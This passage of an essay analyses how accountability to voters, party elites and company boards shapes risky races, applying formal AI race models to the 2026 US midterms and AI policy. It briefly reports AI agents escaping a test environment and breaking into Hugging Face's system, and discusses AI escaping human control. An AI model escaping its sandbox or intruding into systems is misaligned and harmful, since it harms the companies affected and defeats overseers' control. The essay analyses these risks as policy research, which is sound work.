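Fear of punishment can push a leader toward a race or away from it, depending on which failure people would punish more. Deciding against a war usually keeps the peace, but a leader who stays out of a race may lose it, and voters can punish that too. In 1909 the British opposition tried to censure the government for building too few battleships, and hardly anyone suffered later for having built too many.

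### The required odds in a race

The earlier formula for required odds gave holding back a value of zero. For a race, let *B* be the penalty for holding back and being beaten, and *q* the chance of suffering it, so that holding back is worth −*qB*. Let *D* stand for *L* + *rK*, the national loss from failure plus the leader's expected personal loss. The leader races when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*D* is greater than −*qB*, which rearranges to:

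*p* > (*D* − *qB*) / (*G* + *D*)

The numbers in this table are only an illustration. *G* and *L* equal 1 throughout.

| What the leader fears | *rK* | *qB* | Required odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for failure | 2 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Punishment for failure and for being beaten | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Punishment for being beaten, because a disaster would leave nobody to punish failure | 0 | 1 | 0 |

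In the second row, the penalty for being beaten cancels the effect of the threat to the leader's job, as the penalty for refusing to fight did in the earlier war example. In the third row, the leader would race even with no chance of success, because failing is no worse for the leader than being beaten.

That last result looks absurd, and it depends on *L* being only 1. A disaster that ended elections would surely harm the nation far more than that. If *L* were 9, the required odds would be 0.80 even without any threat of removal. But the leader would then be holding back out of concern for the country, which requires believing that the disaster could happen.

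Mistakes about the rival change *q*. Suppose *B* and *rK* are both 2, and an alarmed leader puts the chance of being beaten at 50% when it is really 25%, much as the Admiralty exaggerated the German threat. The required odds of success then fall from 0.625 to 0.50. If the leader also overestimates the chance of success by 0.20, the race begins when the true odds are just over 0.30.

### Cutting corners to finish first

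In the formula, success is a single event, but in a race for a dangerous technology it means both finishing first and avoiding a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) separates the two in a model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

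In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

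*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

If the calculated safety level is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, a *µ* of 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.50, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Lowering enmity to 0.6 raises safety to 0.83 and reduces the chance of disaster to 17%. With five teams and an enmity of 1, each chooses 0.20, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

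Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss voters or directors, so applying their model to accountability is an inference. Punishing a team's leader because a rival succeeded first would have the same effect as raising enmity. Punishing the leader for causing a disaster would make that outcome worth less than 0, say −*k*. The same steps give *s* = [*k* + *µ*(1 + *k*)/*n*] / (*e* + *k*), again capped at 1. The table applies this to two teams, where *µ* is 1 and enmity is 0.6 before any punishment. The penalty for being beaten adds 0.4 to enmity, and the penalty for causing a disaster is 0.5.

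| Leaders face punishment for | Safety level | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster if teams overestimate their safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 | 17% | 37% |
| Being beaten | 0.50 | 50% | 70% |
| Being beaten and causing a disaster | 0.83 | 17% | 37% |
| Causing a disaster | 1.00 | 0% | 20% |

Accountability makes this race much safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether people punish leaders for a disaster or for being beaten. The two penalties can cancel out. If a disaster would leave nobody to punish leaders, only the penalty for being beaten still affects them, and the second row applies.

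In the original model, no team is overconfident, because each knows exactly how much risk it is running. In the last column, both teams overestimate their chance of avoiding disaster by 20 percentage points, up to a limit of 100%. They cut their precautions until the risk they perceive matches the level in the previous column. Punishment changes how much risk they will accept, but in every row the actual risk is still 20 points higher than they think.

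Overconfidence about winning can lead a team to take more precautions, whereas wrongly thinking its AI is safe leads it to take fewer. When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, stronger teams in the model take more care because they can give up some speed and still have a good chance of winning. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a team that has a capability of 0.4 but believes it has 0.6 chooses 0.30 instead of 0.20. Leaders may well overestimate both their lead and the safety of their AI.

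### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was safest when teams knew nothing about any team's capability. When every team's capability is known to all, the leading team can see how close its nearest rival is, and it takes few precautions if the gap is small. This finding counts against the idea that open societies make races safer by exposing the facts.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) showed that the result depends on how decisive the race is. Its model has two competing states and adds luck to the earlier model, in which the team with the highest score always won. If one state is ahead by *k* after subtracting its safety effort, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* measures decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it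 is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

Knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, while states that learn they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, even against a close rival.

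The historical examples show how this might work, but they do not test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile force, hoping the United States would give up. Because the Americans could not check, they built faster, and by 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. The United States sped up in both cases, but the model is about neglecting safety, and a country can speed up without doing that.

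Leaders can also misjudge decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the path looked much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and in secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make states cut corners for an advantage they won't get.

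Their article also comes close to including accountability. It assumes that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, by analogy with evidence that they take more care to avoid casualties in war. A race is then at least as safe when the states in it mind disasters more, whatever they know about each other. But a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it has to keep up with a less careful rival. The article does not test whether elected leaders fear a technological disaster more than autocrats do. Voters who also punish leaders for falling behind could reverse the effect.

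In all these models, teams or states choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break a shared slowdown. Knowing a rival's capability can therefore help sustain restraint over a long race, even though it can encourage corner-cutting when teams choose their safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

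In this model, danger arises when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if the risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. If profits would grow by 10% a year when both race and by 5% when both keep pace with safety, racing together is worth more to them as long as the yearly chance of disaster is below about 5%. If they believe the chance is 4% but it is actually 6%, they will race even though a joint slowdown would be worth more to both.

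### Would states stop out of self-interest?

If the risk is high enough, even selfish competitors may prefer to slow down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) make this argument for a moratorium on superintelligence in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically relevant work. Critics of a moratorium usually object that each state does better by continuing development, whatever a rival does. Roussel and colleagues reply that this is false if leaders think losing control of the technology would be bad enough.

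In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a disaster that harms both. Pausing slows a state down but removes this danger. A safe victory is worth 1, and a disaster is a loss of *C*. The middle row below applies their formulas to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. The last row changes only what the leaders believe about the risk.

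| Risk of disaster that leaders expect from racing | *C* needed to pause if the rival also pauses | *C* needed to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |

Suppose two rival leaders think a disaster would be five times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they expect a 15% risk of disaster, each will pause as long as they trust the other to do the same. If they expect a 5% risk, each will race whatever the other does. Overconfidence about safety can therefore destroy a moratorium that would have benefited both states, even when their leaders correctly judge how bad a disaster would be.

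The 15% is an assumption based on surveys of AI researchers, who have no record of such disasters to learn from. Assuming that a pause removes all danger is probably too generous. Roussel and colleagues also treat *C* as an objective fact and each state as a single decision-maker. They suggest relaxing both assumptions and note that a four-year election cycle may reward short-term choices. Falling behind is worse for a president who expects to lose office over it than it is for the country.

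They argue that losing control is increasingly seen as harmful, and cite experts' warnings, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. These show that officials take the danger more seriously than before, but that is far from being willing to pause.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more worried about how officials would act under pressure. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than lag behind a rival. Cold War slogans such as "Better dead than Red" expressed a similar preference.

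The race formula shows how extreme this preference is, because it implies that a leader will accept a risk of failure of up to (*G* + *qB*) / (*G* + *D*). Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the acceptable risk at three in a million. If there were no penalty for being beaten, a leader with that limit would have to consider the disaster about 333,000 times as bad as success would be good. To accept a 10% risk of the same disaster, a leader would have to consider the prospect of being beaten about a tenth as bad as the disaster.

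Compton's colleagues could calculate the risk and concluded it was below his limit. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of AI self-improvement without risking the disaster the tests are meant to prevent. Leaders would have to rely much more on judgement. If they judged AI safety as badly as the NATO officials judged statements in the survey, they would run a 43% risk when they thought they were accepting a 10% one.

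More competitors make this worse, because if they disagree about what is safe, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". If each of five independent actors had a 20% chance of being overconfident enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one would do so would be 67%. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have made people trust deterrence too much.

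The two 2026 papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, states race when leaders fear a rival's victory more than the risk of disaster, and Rendall and colleagues also think the United States and China have a vital interest in avoiding a race. The sharper disagreement is with *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that military powers want the same capabilities that would trigger a voluntary halt, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of cheating. Roussel and colleagues accept that self-interest may not be enough without a way to verify an agreement. That seems right, because in most cases where their model permits a moratorium, each state still needs to believe that the other has stopped.

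Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They note that much of the talk of a race comes from American sources, including technology companies that gain from it, and that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. If they are right, American leaders may be overestimating *q*, as they did during the missile gap. But public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government does in secret, and China could start racing because it believes the United States already is.

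### Punishing the choice to race

Most of the penalties so far depend on the result, so they have little effect on leaders who are sure of success, and none if a disaster leaves nobody to impose them. Accountability can also apply to the choice itself. Suppose a leader pays a penalty *S* for racing recklessly, whatever happens afterwards. The required odds become:

*p* > (*D* + *S* − *qB*) / (*G* + *D*)

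In the example where nobody could punish a disaster, the required odds were zero. Setting *S* to 1 raises them back to 0.50. If *S* is greater than *G* + *qB*, the required odds rise above 1, so even a leader who is certain of success holds back. No penalty for failure, however large, could deter that leader.

This kind of punishment has to come before the race is decided, so outsiders need to see what a government or company is doing. They also have to punish recklessness without knowing whether it would have ended badly, and some of the leaders they punish will have been right about the odds.

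The penalty also has to outweigh the fear of being beaten. If *G* and *qB* are both 1, *S* must exceed 2 to stop a leader who is certain of success. If the rival has verifiably stopped too, *q* is zero and an *S* above 1 is enough.

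## Would elections check an AI race run by democracies?

Before anyone knows how an AI race will end, voters can use an election to punish a leader for racing recklessly, but they mostly judge results. Elections should therefore restrain leaders best when voters can see a failure before the leader's term ends and trace it to that leader, and when an opposition party offers another policy.

Bad timing alone can weaken this check. George W. Bush won re-election in November 2004, about twenty months after he invaded Iraq. His party lost control of Congress only in 2006, when the occupation was plainly going badly.

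Donald Trump's war with Iran, which began in February 2026, became unpopular sooner. By that November's elections, 62% of voters thought the military action had been the wrong decision, according to early results of an NBC exit poll reported in Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but only 4% of voters in the poll named foreign policy as the country's most important problem. If the war hurt Trump's party, it may have done so mainly through petrol prices, which Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* lists among voters' main concerns.

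### How AI differs from a war

Voters can see from casualties that a war is going badly, but they have no comparable sign that a government is letting companies take too great a risk of losing control of their AI systems. Until something goes wrong, a reckless race looks much like a careful one, because new products keep appearing either way. Accidents give some warning. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. HeadTopics' *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* reports that the incident alarmed lawmakers and led to more calls for regulation.

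The worst results of a policy may also arrive after the people who chose it have left office. The US Constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, so voters can punish his party, but not him, for a disaster after January 2029.

Blame is hard to assign even when the harm is obvious. In the autumn of 2026, disruptions affected Microsoft, CNN and the Federal Aviation Administration. The Trump administration said the incidents were unconnected and that its investigators had ruled out a cyberattack. Most voters had no way to check. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, conceded that it is also hard to tell when automation has caused a layoff, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

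AI policy comes closest to meeting the last condition. The American opposition wanted more missiles during the missile-gap scare, but in 2026 much of the opposition wanted more caution on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he wants to ban superintelligent AI (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, called for a pause on AI development (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). But he campaigned mainly against local data centres, the large computing facilities that train and run AI, and many other Democrats also made them a major theme.

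### What people say they want

The best international evidence on public opinion comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each national sample had at least 2,000 people and roughly matched that country's population by age, gender and education.

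The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features vary, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. The proposals covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

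People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and the others about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The two proposals in a pair often had the same objective, which pulls these figures towards 50%. When the objectives differed, people probably chose the safety-first proposal about 60% of the time. The gaps on the other two features were only about 3 points each.

| Country | Innovation or safety? | Government or firms? | National or international? |
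|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| China | No significant preference, but leaning towards safety | Government | National |

People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly. Whether they were on the left or right made no difference, so a party on either side could take up AI safety without offending its supporters.

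None of the proposals mentioned what a rival country would do. Someone who prefers safety might choose differently after hearing that China would go ahead regardless. People favoured safety about as strongly for AI in warfare, where a rival matters most, as for AI in the workplace, which is somewhat reassuring. But a joint slowdown needs an agreement between the United States and China, and the American and Chinese publics were the only two of the seven that did not favour international regulation.

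American polls also find support for AI safety when the question mentions a drawback. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and only 9% preferred speed. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, says that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but that figure is less useful because hardly anyone opposes safety when it appears to have no drawback.

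### What elected governments did

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, prioritized developing AI quickly. It set out to remove regulations that slow AI down and proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It also called for research on controlling AI systems and for tests of dangerous capabilities.

At an event with technology executives in September 2026, Trump said of the contest with China, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser." The same month, he and six technology companies signed a White House Accord that calls for the companies to use internal controls and outside auditors. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds almost nothing to *S*, the race formula's penalty for racing recklessly. Honest auditors could still make leaders' estimates of the risk more accurate.

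The Republican-led Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). But it refused to stop the states from passing their own. In May 2025 the House voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the race to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

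California then passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has restricted AI in hiring and therapy. Incident reports could give voters the information they most lack by making failures easier to see and trace. But the California law's penalties are weak, because it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company worth hundreds of billions.

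The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. But that summer the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027 or, in some cases, August 2028.

Lundgren and Tallberg judge the EU's approach closest to what people want and the American approach furthest from it, even when measured against what Americans want. The European delay suggests that leaders can depart from those preferences with little political consequence when the subject is technical. Few voters follow a rule's start date as closely as the companies that must comply with it.

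### The November 2026 elections

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans.

The clearest votes on AI were local. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, as Bonatesta reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (2026). They approved 27 measures that limited or criticised data centres, including five full bans and three six-month pauses, and rejected 13 that favoured them.

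Investors took these votes seriously. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. The measures that passed are milder than that forecast implies. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* reports that many apply only to large sites or for a limited time, and that state law often protects approved projects. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that Ohio held more of these votes than any other state, but that its permitted projects will mostly go ahead.

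Few opponents of data centres were thinking about a race to superintelligence. In August 2026, survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans about having a data centre built in their community, and reported the results in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Overall, 65% were opposed, as were 52% of Republicans. When asked for reasons, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and power. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry.

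Congress stopped the supersonic airliner in 1971 after similar opposition, and that decision prevented the noise people feared. Blocking a data centre in Ohio, by contrast, may leave a company with less computing power than it wanted, but it gives the company no new reason to test its systems more carefully.

#### The money

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy. NDTV Profit gives these figures, which date from shortly after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

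| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

Leading the Future has the better record because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its money. Similarly, a state that attacks only weak neighbours will win most of its wars. AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

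The most expensive AI contest was a Democratic primary in New York that June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute his defeat to the technology industry's money. NDTV Profit's figures for two political networks suggest otherwise, since Public First spent $15 million to help Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, both won seats in Congress with Public First's support.

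The AI industry's riskier bets in the general election did badly. According to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), the largest was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in that state. She lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. White reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. But one cryptocurrency group supplied $166 million of the $250 million that the two industries spent, so this record mostly reflects that group's choices.

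#### Did AI change votes?

Polls taken around the election seem to conflict. In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1% of voters said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any issue on his list.

The difference probably comes from the questions, since a voter can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), most named the economy or the state of democracy as the most important issue. About four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to Trump.

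An issue changes an election only if it changes how people vote or whether they vote, and many of the voters who called data centres crucial would have voted Democratic anyway. If one in twenty of all those who called data centres crucial switched from Republican to Democrat because of the issue, they would make up just over 1% of all voters and move the gap between the parties by about 2.3 points. This is enough to decide a close race, but it would explain little of a Democratic win in South Carolina.

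In the August survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. The researchers think Republicans may have lost votes because of their ties to an unpopular industry. Supporting Democrats may also have led people to oppose data centres, because Democratic candidates spent months telling their supporters that data centres were a bad idea.

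### Are leaders changing course?

Accountability works by making leaders anticipate how voters will react, so leaders' behaviour before an election can be better evidence of it than the result. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as the backlash grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Gina Hinojosa, the opponent who went on to beat him, called the pause one "in name only".

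Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centres and won another term. Because one governor won and the other lost, their results don't show that the change helped. But both seem to have believed voters might punish them. In Florida, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he still came out in favour of state AI regulation.

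It will be harder for voters to change federal policy. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats will need at least four Republicans. Trump promised before the election to be "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The Senate exceeded two-thirds on 9 November, when it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protection for consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, but that bill is about electricity rather than the AI race.

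Hashim thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a law must be light enough to survive Trump's veto, and would welcome a light law. Londono is probably right about the next two years, unless Trump changes his mind. Sanders thinks Trump might, because he "changes his mind every day".

Trump can't veto a hearing, however. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), lawyers at the law firm WilmerHale expect the new majorities to use subpoenas to examine how companies test their models before release and whether the government's testing centre is independent. Such hearings could correct false confidence, which a limit on data centres cannot do. But members would have to be willing to press witnesses about the risks, and few did so before the vote on Iraq.

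### The language of a race

Leaders who want to avoid these questions can talk about China instead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice-President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their armies.

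Presenting AI development as a race against China changes the question voters and legislators ask, much as the Bush administration changed the question before the Iraq war. Someone who doubts that AI is safe may still support racing if the only alternative presented is a Chinese victory. The public can't easily check how close China is, just as it couldn't easily check claims about Soviet missiles in 1960.

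Abiri mainly replies that a lead in AI does not last. He notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In the race formula, this lowers *B*, the penalty for being beaten. Suppose that victory brings the leader a gain of 1, failure brings a total loss of 3, and the chance of being beaten is one half. If being beaten means a few months in second place, with a *B* of 0.2, the leader needs a chance of victory of about 0.73 before racing. If it means permanent defeat, with a *B* of 4, a chance of 0.25 is enough.

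Some experts do expect the winner's lead to be permanent. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters think that once AI can do AI research, even a small lead will keep growing until one country can disarm all the others. Abiri's figures on past gaps between chatbots do not refute this view, because it concerns systems that did not exist when the figures were collected.

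But the doctrine also assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues point out that this assumption separates it from the view that superintelligent AI would escape control and probably destroy or permanently disempower humanity. A leader who accepts the doctrine therefore has two reasons to race, a great fear of losing and great confidence of succeeding. The talk of China supports only the fear, and a leader can repeat it for years without having to defend the confidence.

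Abiri shows that officials and companies use this argument, but not that it has changed many minds. An administration friendly to business might have deregulated anyway. The argument failed in the Senate in 2025, when all but one senator voted to let states keep regulating. Voters in 40 local contests also opposed data centres despite the argument.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Voters have begun to restrain leaders on matters they can see from their homes, and talk of China has little effect on those matters. But a president can still point to a rival to justify ignoring voters on how fast to develop the most powerful systems. The new Congress may even add to the pressure to race. In November both parties pushed for stricter limits on selling advanced chips to China, after reports that a suspected Chinese agent had targeted the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

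### Accountability in China

China's leaders face no competitive elections, but senior members of the Communist Party can in principle remove them. The political scientist Jessica Weeks found that leaders who answer to such a civilian elite start conflicts no more readily than elected leaders do. Her finding may apply less well to China under Xi Jinping, who abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and filled the party's top committee with allies in 2022.

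A party elite that could act would have some advantages over voters. Its members can see secret reports and need not wait for an election, so they could punish a reckless decision before it led to disaster. But they might prefer to punish falling behind, since their own power depends on China's strength. Across Lundgren and Tallberg's seven countries, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. These people were not party officials, so the result is only a hint of what a party elite would want.

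Ordinary Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of AI regulation in the survey. Their support may not put much pressure on the government, which already combines rapid development with central control. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise its policies to a pollster.

Outsiders know little about what risks Chinese leaders are willing to take, and this affects accountability in the United States too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, but American voters can't check this for themselves. They depend largely on what their government and the AI industry tell them, and both use the race to argue against regulation.

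## Do company boards restrain overconfident chief executives?

Company directors are in some ways better placed than voters to restrain an overconfident leader. They can read confidential reports, refuse to approve a plan and dismiss a chief executive without waiting for an election. Their effect is also easier to study than that of elections on war, because there are thousands of companies, while Desch counts only sixteen cases in Reiter and Stam's data in which a democracy started a war.

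### Options held too long

Researchers comparing thousands of chief executives need some sign of what each one believes. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2005), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for that sign in how executives handle their own money.

A stock option lets an executive buy shares in the company at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the executive can buy a share, sell it and keep $40. A chief executive's job, reputation and savings already depend on the company, so one who dislikes risk would normally take the profit and invest it elsewhere, even though waiting might bring more. Options usually last ten years. Malmendier and Tate call chief executives overconfident if they ever kept an option into its last year when the shares were already at least 40% above the fixed price.

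About 20% of chief executives met this test in a sample of large American companies from 1980 to 1994, and about 40% did in later data, according to Malmendier and Tate's 2015 review, *Behavioral CEOs*. The increase may not mean much, because companies gave out far more options in the late 1990s and executives therefore had more opportunities to hold one too long.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), also by Malmendier and Tate, considers several other possible reasons why these executives held their options. If they had good inside information, they should have profited by waiting, but they typically did worse than if they had sold and spread their money across other investments. A taste for risk would not obviously explain why they preferred to pay for takeovers in cash. Business journalists were also more likely to describe them as confident or optimistic.

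However, the test may partly measure lower ability. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared it with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Those who held their options too long had many of the traits that psychologists associate with overconfidence, but they also had lower general ability. Some of the bad decisions that researchers blame on overconfidence may therefore result from lower ability instead.

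Malmendier and Tate describe more direct evidence from a survey of American finance chiefs. Between 2001 and 2011, the finance chiefs repeatedly gave a range that they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's future return, but the actual return fell within it only 36% of the time. They were about as badly calibrated as the NATO officials, although they were forecasting the whole market, not their own companies.

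### Spending and takeovers

Malmendier and Tate argue that overconfident chief executives overrate both their new projects and the company they already run, so they think investors price its shares too low. These executives spend the company's cash freely but are reluctant to raise money by selling new shares, so they do not always spend too much.

Suppose a company is worth $400 million and needs $100 million for a project worth $110 million. Its chief executive thinks the company is worth $500 million and the project $120 million. If the company has enough cash, the chief executive rightly approves the project. If it has to sell shares, investors who value everything correctly will want 19.6% of a business worth $510 million. The chief executive thinks the existing shareholders' 80.4% would then be worth $498 million, less than the $500 million they have now, and turns down a good project.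 With enough cash, the chief executive would also spend $100 million on a project worth only $95 million after overvaluing it by $10 million.

Overconfidence has a small effect on investment in Malmendier and Tate's data for 1997 to 2012. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 1.2 cents more investment under overconfident chief executives than under others. The difference was 1.9 cents at companies with weak credit ratings or unrated debt, and zero at companies with strong ratings. The effect was not significant in a second version of the options test, which covers only the years after 2006.

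The difference is larger for takeovers. Malmendier and Tate found that among 394 big American companies between 1980 and 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher if the chief executive was overconfident. If other chief executives had a 10% chance of making one in a given year, an overconfident one would have had a chance of about 15.5%. Investors also liked these deals less. Over the three days around the announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% if its chief executive was overconfident, compared with 0.12% for other buyers. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $90 million instead of $12 million. Investors can misjudge a merger, but they have no obvious reason to undervalue overconfident executives' mergers in particular.

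### The Sarbanes-Oxley test

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act and new stock-exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of directors who were independent of management, and an audit committee made up entirely of them. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2015) used this change to test whether independent boards restrain overconfident chief executives.

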